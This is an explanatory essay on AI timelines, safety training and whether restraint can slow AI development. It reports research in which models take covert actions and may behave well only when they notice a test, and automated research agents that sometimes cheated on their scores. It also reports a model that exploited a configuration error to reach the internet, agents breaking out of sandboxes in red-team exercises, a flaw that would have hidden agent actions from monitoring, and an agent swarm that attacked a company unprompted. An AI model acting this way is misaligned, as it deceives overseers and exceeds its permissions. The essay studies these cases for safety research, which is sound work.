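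Much of the disagreement is about what a trend in test scores means for work outside the tests. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need before it could replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In April, Kokotajlo had lowered his own guess from three years to one because a new model impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months:

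log₂(3) × 4 ≈ 6.3

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop in AI progress into three steps. Better AI does more research work, more research work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks the first step is much stronger than he had expected, so he now expects full automation of AI research sooner. But the second step could still weaken if researchers run out of computing power for experiments, so he calls an explosive acceleration after full automation "far from inevitable".

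Small differences in assumptions matter a great deal to AI forecasts. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 a little below 50% and tells people to prepare for both an early and a late arrival. He adds that it would come later if companies or governments chose to slow down. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 also assumes that nobody deliberately slows down very much. Its authors want such a slowdown, so they clearly don't regard the forecast as a reason to do nothing.

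### Can two equally capable models behave differently?

Even if the earlier date is right, we can't infer from it whether the systems that arrive will be dangerous or safe. We can test whether capability determines how a model behaves by changing only the model's safety training and seeing whether its behavior changes.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, did this in September 2025. Their paper is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues. They looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information from the user. They then trained two OpenAI models to reason about a written set of principles against such behavior before acting. On 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, the rates of covert action were:

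| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

The training lowered o3's rate of covert actions by 12.6 percentage points, a 97% reduction. It didn't eliminate them, but it made them much rarer in a model that already existed.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI systems to do safety research on ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce it in a much smaller model. Each agent read existing research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, and used the model's score to plan the next attempt. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours.

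Each method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, if a model is honest in 40% of tests before training and 70% after, the method has closed half of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five sets of tests by taking their geometric mean, which is zero if any set shows no improvement. They also threw out any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

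The agents reduced all ten kinds of bad behavior. The top methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then used another program to test the models in difficult conversations of up to five turns, and the trained versions did better in almost every comparison.

They also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the ten problems, giving each person up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which makes it look better than it is.

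In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had received most of its usual safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the model's score for good behavior to 65%. The version Anthropic released, with the full training, scored 72%.

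In all these experiments, the model's size stayed the same and the extra training was tiny compared with its earlier training. The scaling law would predict almost the same loss before and after. Two models can therefore be equally capable and differ greatly in how often they deceive people.

### Good behavior under test

A model may behave well because it can tell that someone is testing it. Schoen and colleagues found that models often mentioned the possibility of a test in their written reasoning. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the models more aware of this possibility, and more common when they made them less aware. They couldn't rule out that awareness explained part of the drop.

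It is possible to work out how much this could matter. Suppose that before training, o3 never noticed a test, so 13% was its true rate. Suppose that afterwards it noticed some share of the tests and always behaved well in those. All the remaining covert actions then come from the tests it didn't notice:

| Share of tests it notices after training | Covert actions in tests it doesn't notice |
|---|---|
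| 0% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 97% | 13% |

In the last row, the training has only taught the model to recognise tests. In the third row, it has still removed more than two thirds of the covert actions that would occur outside tests. Test awareness would have to be nearly complete to explain the whole improvement, but it could easily make the improvement look larger than it is. Chen and colleagues guarded against this in their experiments on larger models by rejecting methods that made a model more likely to notice a test.

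A real improvement may also not last. Companies often keep training a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, and this could bring the bad behavior back. Chen and colleagues didn't test for that.

The agents might cheat too. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by luck, and none of the 39 became a method they reported. But they note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and one that tried harder might corrupt the results without anyone noticing.

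How much a lasting reduction in bad behavior lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on how much of that risk comes from the behavior. If half of the risk comes from the kind of deception the tests detect, and training removes 80% of that deception in actual use, the risk falls by 40%. If only 1% comes from it, even perfect training would lower the risk by only 1%. Nobody has measured these shares. Some of the most dangerous failures may have no test, because they are too rare to show up in existing models or haven't appeared yet.

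Chen and colleagues also worry that safety research will fall behind. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour. But some failures might appear only after an AI system has worked on its own for days, and researchers would need many such runs to see one. Capability is often easier to measure, so it may improve faster.

These are reasons to be unsure how large the benefit of safety training is, but not to think it is zero. Someone would have to show that it is zero to conclude from the charts that the work is pointless. A doctor who knows that a drug lowers blood pressure may not know how many heart attacks it will prevent, but she doesn't assume it will prevent none.

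### What the trends settle

Scaling laws can be used to estimate roughly how well a model will predict text once someone has chosen its size and training data, at least if it isn't far larger than the models used to fit the formula. Trends in test scores suggest that AI systems will probably be considerably more capable in a year or two if companies keep spending as they have. METR found no major obstacle to progress at Anthropic in the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. None of this determines what companies will train their systems to do, or how often the systems will deceive the people who rely on them.

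The trends affect which safety work is worth doing, because the work has to be ready in time. Suppose a research project will produce nothing until January 2028 and will be useless if AI has automated all white-collar work by then. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, the project loses between 35% and 65% of its expected value. On the cautious forecaster's, which spreads a 40% chance over the years to 2050, it loses very little. A training method that takes 60 hours to find can be useful on either forecast if it still works when nobody is testing the model.

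## Can restraint change the course of AI, or only delay it?

AI's recent trends will continue only if companies keep paying for bigger models and longer training, so companies could slow these trends by spending less. Barnett and colleagues argue in *The future of AI is already written* that this would achieve very little. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where any barriers people put in its way "will only delay the inevitable". Their view is a strong form of technological determinism, which holds that human choices do not affect which technologies arise or roughly when.

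The three of them founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. They gain if engineers believe that someone will build this technology anyway. That is a reason to check their argument carefully, but it doesn't show that it is wrong.

### The argument

1. Inventors who know nothing of each other often make the same discovery at about the same time.
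2. Societies cut off from each other develop many of the same technologies.
3. When a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, attempts to prevent it fail.
4. AI that replaces workers will have such advantages over AI that only helps them.
5. Therefore people will build AI that can do every job, and the only choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do it.

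Barnett and colleagues add that we should speed up full automation because it would bring abundance and medical cures.

Even if all of this is right about what people will build, it doesn't settle how much harm the technology will do. Nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years when, in September 1983, Soviet early-warning equipment signaled that five American missiles were incoming. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm and didn't report an attack. He was right, but a different officer might have passed the warning on, and Soviet leaders might have launched their own missiles and killed millions of people.

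Barnett's forecasts also leave open how well people will live after AI automates their work. In an earlier article, quoted in Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*, he guessed that there was a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below what people need to survive within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. Mechanize has since argued that governments will redistribute enough wealth for most people to live well. If so, full automation could leave people either rich or destitute, depending on what governments do.

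*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by someone who accepts a good deal of technological determinism, argues that reducing harm is worthwhile even when the outcome is inevitable, using the end of the British Empire as an example. Britain was too small to govern America, India, Canada and Australia forever, so they were all going to become independent. But Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. Someone who could have made India's path more like Canada's would have had good reason to try.

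### Telephones and wheels

Different inventors sometimes make the same discovery at almost the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way of smelting aluminum in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone on the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design, so we would still have telephones if Bell had given up.

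This is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable, but much weaker evidence that inventors as a group couldn't have held back, since Bell and Gray were both trying to build a telephone. Similarly, neither of the two assassins alone could have saved the dictator by refusing to shoot, but he would have lived if both had refused.

Barnett and colleagues also estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Drago replies that people chose to create the conditions for such models. Google published the design that modern language models use, though keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donors who didn't expect a return. Drago thinks that choices like these brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can verify that number, but if a few decisions can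 bring a technology forward by even five years, other decisions could presumably have delayed it.

The Spanish who reached Mexico in 1519 found cities with street grids, irrigated fields, currency and a hereditary nobility, although the two civilisations had developed separately for over 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues also include the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations made independently. But as Drago points out, people in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys and never used them for carts. They had good roads, including one over sixty miles long. Some historians attribute the absence of carts to a lack of suitable animals to pull them, but people could have pushed wheelbarrows.

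A determinist can answer that they would have started using carts eventually. Drago objects that this makes the theory unfalsifiable, because however long a society goes without a technology, a determinist can say it needed more time. A prediction without a date is indeed hard to test, and it also allows for very long delays. People in Mesopotamia were writing roughly two thousand years before anyone in the Americas, so even inventions eventually made on both sides of the Atlantic could arrive at very different times. If restraint could delay dangerous AI for that long, few people would object that it was only a delay.

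The same invention can also have different effects in different places. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but Chinese has thousands of characters and a printer needed type for all of them. In Europe, where a few dozen letters were enough, printing spread quickly and helped split the Church.

### Attempts to hold a technology back

Governments have restricted technologies such as nuclear power, but Barnett and colleagues say this was easy because coal, gas and oil could do the same job for about the same price. They think the real test is whether people can do without a technology that has no substitute and offers a large advantage.

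Drago objects that this is narrower than the original claim that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right. He also suspects that it is circular. If we call an advantage overwhelming only when people went on to develop the technology, history can't contain a counterexample. To test the claim fairly, we have to judge the advantage by something else, such as what governments and companies expected at the time.

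Nuclear weapons are the best example for Barnett and colleagues. Their advantage was obvious, and several countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa built six and then dismantled them. No country has used one in war since 1945. Restraint came too late to prevent nuclear weapons, but it probably limited which countries have them, and perhaps also their use.

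The essay doesn't discuss biological weapons. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and a 1972 treaty banned developing and stockpiling these weapons. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which supports the view that states won't give up an advantage just because they promised to. But most countries have never built these weapons, even though many could. Barnett and colleagues could say that the advantage was never large, because germs are slow, unreliable and dangerous to the army that releases them. The Soviet government spent heavily on them for years, so it evidently disagreed.

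Human cloning looks like a success for restraint. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. Barnett and colleagues accept this as a counterexample but think we can learn little from it, because a country that cloned its best scientists would have to wait decades for the clones to grow up, and cloning has been feasible for only about one generation. Their argument seems right. AI can produce benefits within months, so we can't infer from cloning that companies would give it up.

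Encryption is the clearest case of restraint failing. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, prosecuted developers and promoted the Clipper Chip, which gave the government a way to read encrypted messages. These efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet, where anyone could copy a good program for free once one person had published it.

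Anyone who obtains a trained AI model's parameters can copy them as easily as an encryption program. But training the most capable models, like building nuclear weapons, is expensive and hard to hide. It takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can afford, and data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Governments therefore have a better chance of controlling who trains these models than of recalling one that has leaked.

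### Can people create a substitute?

Restricting ozone-depleting chemicals worked better than any of these. Fridges and spray cans used them for decades before scientists found that the chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and have since ended almost all production.

This was possible only because manufacturers had substitutes, as Barnett and colleagues would say, but manufacturers brought most of them to market after it became clear that governments would restrict the old chemicals. Whether a technology has a substitute can therefore depend on whether people decide to look for one.

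Drago makes this argument using solar power, which was once far too expensive to compete with coal. Governments subsidised it because they were worried about the climate, manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply as they made more of them, and it is now competitive. He calls this differential technological development, which means speeding up safer technologies relative to more dangerous ones.

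Barnett and colleagues argue that AI that replaces people must eventually prevail over AI that assists them, because a person with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Drago answers that companies could instead build tools that make workers more productive, or systems that are superhuman at one task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. He thinks tools have more potential customers than replacements do, so the companies that make them may learn faster. But he also thinks this opportunity may pass, because people who have lost their jobs can't buy tools to help them do those jobs.

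Drago's company, Workshop Labs, is building AI systems that work for individual people, so he has a commercial interest too. He admits he can't guarantee his approach will work. The robots in the cleaning example do have an advantage, and a tool that needs a person's attention will struggle to match it at any price. His argument is more convincing for the next few years, while people still do many jobs better than AI, than for the long run.

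Drago is less convincing when he says that people who truly believe their cause is inevitable don't need to do anything about it. He considers it inconsistent that Marx thought revolution was inevitable and wrote a pamphlet calling for one. But on Chrysippus's view of fate, the revolution and the pamphlet might be fated together. Barnett and colleagues can likewise believe that full automation is inevitable and still want it sooner. They can't treat delay as unimportant, though, because their reason for working at Mechanize is that the date matters.

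### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, the leading AI companies began to slow some of their work. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers have to slow down and can't overtake. He said the comparison was imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it resumed training on 1 October after tightening security and blocking internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which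 OpenAI says it fixed. METR and Redwood Research, which had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, reported other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

Also in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits, and that the United States seek an understanding with China.

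Anthropic has since delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that no security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

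UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety and security, with more than a hundred other staff to follow. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will make up for only some of the lost time. The company says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

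On the day Anthropic explained its delay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people, but also said it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Anthropic's measures are temporary. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented them as experiments and thinks self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

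President Trump has been sceptical of calls to slow down, according to UA.News' Chinese-language article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI companies use, doesn't think the industry needs to slow down. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public for the first time, raising $81.3 billion from investors who presumably expect it to keep growing.

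All of this is consistent with Barnett and colleagues, who said that people could delay AI. The pauses were short, lasting a few weeks in September and six weeks in the winter. But they do count against the more extreme view that competition is too fierce for any company to stop for even a month. Anthropic's share price rose by 16% on the day that Amodei explained the delay. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because a broker recommended the shares and they joined a major stock index on the same day, but investors clearly didn't panic.

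The pauses may also have been good business. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggests that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. Each new model costs far more than the last, and a company that slows down can more easily show investors how it will make a profit. If he is right, the pauses are weaker evidence of how much the companies would sacrifice for safety. But they also weaken the case for determinism, which assumes that economic incentives always push companies to go faster.

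### What a delay is worth

Suppose delay is all that restraint can achieve. Let the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe be 30% if it arrives now, and suppose that each year of preparation lowers the risk by two percentage points. Two years of preparation then lower the risk to 26%. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the delay saves this many lives in expectation:

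0.04 × 8 billion = 320 million

The delay also has a cost, because people have to wait for the benefits. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI would lead to medical advances that prevented a third of those deaths, or 20 million a year. If AI arrived now, there would be a 70% chance of getting these benefits without a catastrophe, so the expected cost of waiting two years is:

0.7 × 2 × 20 million = 28 million

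The delay is well worth it on these figures. Even if AI would prevent every death in the world, 84 million people would die because of the delay, and it would still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than about one percentage point. If people whom AI saved could live for centuries, each death during the delay would be a greater loss than usual, but so would each death in a catastrophe.

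The answer changes if the catastrophe were smaller. If it killed 100 million people, lowering its probability by four percentage points would save only four million lives in expectation, while waiting would lose seven times as many. *Water Above the Ocean* also raises concerns about children who will die because cures come too late, and about disasters that AI could have prevented. It supports introducing self-driving cars as soon as possible because they could save millions of lives. A government could reduce the harm from delay by allowing these cars while still restricting the training of the most capable models.

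The benefit of delay depends on what people do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models deceive people and break into computers, so researchers can study these problems in them. He believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is an estimate by the head of an AI company, and the two points a year in the example could be much too high or too low. The second year may also help less than the first if researchers solve the easy problems first.

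If preparation lowers the risk by two points a year, six weeks of it would lower the risk by about 0.23 points. Anthropic's delay will probably achieve less, partly because its smaller-scale research continues and partly because its rivals are still working. If another company is three weeks behind, it can build an equally powerful model three weeks later, whatever Anthropic does.

A delay can even increase the risk if only careful companies slow down. Suppose they would certainly have arrived first if they hadn't waited, and that after waiting two years there is a probability *q* that a careless rival, whose system has a 40% risk of causing a catastrophe, arrives before them. The total risk is then:

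(1 − q) × 0.26 + q × 0.40 = 0.26 + 0.14q

This is more than the original 30% if *q* is above 2/7, or about 29%. So a careful company shouldn't stop for two years if it thinks there is an even chance that a careless one would overtake it. It could still stop for as long as its lead lasts. Amodei wants the United States to keep restricting chip exports to China partly for this reason.

### When expecting a race helps to cause one

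How likely a rival is to overtake depends partly on what the rival expects. Suppose two companies each decide whether to race or hold back. The first number in each cell is what the outcome is worth to company A, and the second is what it is worth to company B:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each developer does best if both hold back, because they share the market and face less risk of a catastrophe. If only one races, it wins the market, but a catastrophe would hurt it too, so its payoff is 3 and the other's is 0. If both race, neither falls behind, but a catastrophe is more likely.

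If A is sure that B will hold back, it should hold back too, because 4 is more than 3. If it is sure that B will race, it should race, because 2 is more than 0. Let *p* be A's credence that B will hold back. Then the expected values are:

- Hold back: 4p.
- Race: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p.

Holding back is better if *p*, the chance that the other company holds back, is more than two thirds. If A thinks there is an 80% chance that B will hold back, holding back is worth 3.2 to A and racing is worth 2.8. At 50%, holding back is worth 2 and racing is worth 2.5. The same is true of B, so if each puts the chance at 50%, they both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back. Each company can then point to the other's racing as proof that it was right to expect a race.

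An essay that persuades companies that nobody can hold back makes them less likely to hold back. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls the belief that AI will inevitably end in disaster "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He still accepts that powerful AI will come, since the same essay describes humanity's passage through this period as inevitable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that stopping AI is neither feasible nor desirable, but he rejects the view that AI has a fixed probability of disaster, which he compares to rolling cosmic dice. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully companies train their models and whether they are willing to hold them back.

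Anthropic's critics say its behavior encourages the race. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but he thinks a leading company can also make its rivals more careful. For example, he asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practices. Mowshowitz (2026) likes this but doesn't think it makes up for the harm. He argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race to superintelligence leads others to race too, and that even its best safety practices are far from adequate.

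In the example, a company can have good reason to hold back without being certain that its rival will, and outside evaluators could help by making promises easier to check. If evaluators inside company B raised A's confidence that B will hold back from 50% to 80%, A would do better to hold back too. The evaluators would help even more if B knew this, since B's decision depends on what it expects A to do.

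But the real payoffs may be different. Suppose racing while the other company holds back is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner takes most of the market and doesn't worry much about catastrophe. Then the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is better whatever the other company does, since 5 is more than 4 and 2 is more than 0. Trust alone wouldn't stop the race, because even a company that was certain its rival would hold back would do better to race.

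A penalty could still help. If the government imposed a fine worth 3 on any company that raced, racing would be worth 2 against a rival that held back and −1 against one that raced. Holding back would be better in both cases. The Montreal Protocol did something similar by restricting trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, which made staying out less attractive.

The companies may not be able to make such an arrangement by themselves. Regulators might treat competitors that agree to slow down as an illegal cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. Amodei instead proposes a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, and would let regulators block training or release when a model's capabilities have outpaced its safety. He hasn't proposed specific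 thresholds.

An American law that fined companies for racing would change the payoffs for American companies, but a Chinese company could still race without paying the fine. The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It could help each government find out what the other's companies are doing, but it doesn't commit either country to slowing down.

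## What is safety work worth when disaster looks nearly certain?

A two-year delay was worthwhile when it lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe from 30% to 26%. Some people think the risk is far higher. If humanity's chance of survival is only 0.1%, work that doubles it still leaves a 99.8% chance of catastrophe. The heart patient with a 99.9% risk of dying was in the same position.

### How much the estimates differ

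In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. When AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, the median was 10%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that only about a tenth of those invited took part, and that probably too few of them came from the leading AI companies.

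The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a narrower catastrophe, an AI-related event in which more than a tenth of the world's people die within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly.

Some people who work on the problem give higher figures. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of more than 95% from Eliezer Yudkowsky and 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It also warns that "doom" means extinction to some people and a permanent loss of power to others.

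These estimates of the chance of extinction are opinions, and nobody would be left to confirm a prediction of extinction that came true. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks a 10% chance of extinction within a decade is not unreasonable, but says in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable.

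Answers to survey questions about AI can also depend heavily on the wording. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they gave even odds of automating every occupation only by 2098. The extinction question seems less sensitive to wording, since AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that three versions of it all had medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. But consistent answers aren't necessarily right. When Kauk put the question to 241 language models, their answers clustered around 10%, much more tightly than the researchers' answers had, probably because the models were repeating what people had written.

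Khlaaf's objection is a good reason not to rely on any one of these numbers. But someone deciding whether to do safety work mainly needs to know how much it would lower the risk, and experts tend to think that precautions help. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. If nothing changed, they gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030. With practical precautions, only five were above 10%. These estimates are also opinions, but they do address the effect of precautions.

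### Odds and the success curve

The odds of survival are the probability of surviving divided by the probability of not surviving. A 50% chance has odds of 1 to 1, and a 1% chance has odds of 1 to 99. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one to the log odds. Doubling the odds raises a survival chance of *p* to 2*p*/(1 + *p*).

| Chance of survival | Log odds | Chance after doubling the odds | Gain in percentage points |
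|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −10.0 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | −6.6 | 2.0% | 1 |
| 10% | −3.2 | 18.2% | 8 |
| 50% | 0 | 66.7% | 17 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 94.7% | 5 |
| 99% | 6.6 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

A graph of the chance of survival against its log odds is shaped like a stretched S, steepest at 50% and nearly flat at both ends. A project that moves the log odds by a fixed amount therefore does the most good when the chance of survival is somewhere in the middle. It does less when survival is very unlikely, because too much else is likely to go wrong, or when survival is very likely, because little risk is left to remove.

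People who disagree about the risk of catastrophe can still agree that safety work is worth doing. If the work doubled the odds of survival, someone who puts the risk at 20% would expect the chance of survival to rise by 9 percentage points, and someone who puts it at 80% would expect a rise of 13. The gain would be small only for someone whose estimate was very close to 0% or 100%.

Even at the bottom of the curve, raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% saves eight million of today's eight billion people in expectation. A single researcher won't double the odds, but suppose her career multiplies them by 1.001. If the chance of survival is 0.1%, her career adds about one in a million to it, which saves 8,000 lives in expectation. At 50%, the same career would save about two million. So a pessimist has less reason to do safety work than someone who puts survival at 50%, but she may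 still have more reason to do it than to do almost anything else. This assumes that we don't ignore such small changes in probability, and that her work changes the odds at all.

### Death with dignity

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that humanity was almost certainly not going to survive AI. He thought people who expect this find it hard to keep working, because a chance that rounds to 0% still rounds to 0% when doubled. He suggested they aim to help humanity "die with dignity", and he defined dignity as humanity's log odds of survival. A project that doubles the odds adds one point of dignity, whether the chance of survival starts at 0.1% or 50%.

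Some readers took the date to mean he was joking. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to his essay, says he had made nearly all the same points on other days. He also wasn't telling people to accept their deaths quietly, since that wouldn't improve the odds of survival.

One objection is that log odds are not what we care about. Suppose that humanity's chance of survival is either 0.1% or 1%, each equally likely, and that a free test would reveal which. Our present chance is the average, 0.55%, and its log odds are −7.5. After the test, the log odds will be either −10.0 or −6.6, which average −8.3. Someone who wanted high log odds for their own sake would therefore refuse the test, which seems strange because learning the result kills nobody and might help us plan.

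Yudkowsky doesn't seem to value log odds in this way. He wrote that he had worked hardest when he thought the chance of survival was closer to 50%, because the curve was steeper there, and that he was now trying a little less hard. If he cared only about log odds, the steepness of the curve wouldn't have mattered to him.

Log odds are a more useful measure of progress when survival needs many contributions. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1%, and each of ten projects would double the odds. All ten together would raise the odds from 1:999 to 1,024:999, a 50.6% chance. One project alone would add 0.1 percentage points, but dropping one of the ten would lower the chance from 50.6% to 33.9%. Somebody who judged each project by what it would achieve alone might cancel all ten.

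However, anyone who expects the other nine projects to go ahead and succeed should already put the chance of survival at about 34%. A person whose 0.1% estimate already accounts for everything others are likely to do can take no comfort from the example.

### Playing to your outs

*Don't die with dignity* does not dispute Yudkowsky's strategy, but it calls his slogan demoralising and takes a different one from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly works out which cards could still save her, called her "outs", and plays so that she will win if she draws one. If two of the forty cards left in her deck would save her, she has a 5% chance of drawing one next turn. She would give up that chance if she tried only to lose more slowly.

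The slogan is more cheerful, but it may be more dangerous. Commenters on the essay pointed out that a card player knows what is in her deck, but nobody knows all the ways AI might turn out well. A person who thinks his own plan is the only hope might ruin somebody else's without noticing. One commenter added that doing enormous damage is much easier than solving the problem, so a few people who turned to desperate measures could outweigh many who did useful research. The essay's author replied that such people usually carry out their plans badly. That is probably true of most of them, but a few exceptions could still do enormous damage.

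The card player also has nothing to lose, because losing badly is no worse for her than losing narrowly. People working on AI can reason like her only if they are right that the situation is desperate.

### Doubt about one's own model

Suppose a pessimist has a detailed argument that the chance of survival is 0.1%. She is 90% sure that the argument is right. If it is wrong, she thinks the chance is 50%. Doubling the odds in both cases then adds, in percentage points:

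- If her argument is right: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.
- If it is wrong: 0.1 × 16.7 = 1.67.

About 95% of the total gain of 1.76 points comes from the possibility that she is wrong, so she should give a lot of weight to work that would help if the problem is easier than she thinks.

Yudkowsky might say that 10% is far too high. He points out that when engineers are wrong about a new kind of rocket, it seldom flies better than they expected. But even if the pessimist is 99% sure of her argument, the 1% chance that it is wrong accounts for 63% of the gain.

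With 10% doubt, though, her overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%, rather than 0.1%. If she insists that 0.1% already allows for every way she might be wrong, she can't give the 50% case a credence of more than 0.2%. Doubling the odds then adds at most 0.1 points. Doubt therefore makes the work look more valuable only if her original figure left it out.

Doubt about doom also makes reckless plans look worse. Suppose a drastic scheme would halve the odds of survival. If the chance of survival is 0.1%, the scheme lowers it by about 0.05 percentage points, and someone might think there is little to lose. If the chance is 50%, the scheme lowers it to about 33%, a loss of 17 points. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the higher estimate is right, and a 90% chance that the lower one is, would expect to lose about 1.7 points. That is 34 times the loss expected by someone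 who is sure of the lower estimate.

### Planning for a convenient world

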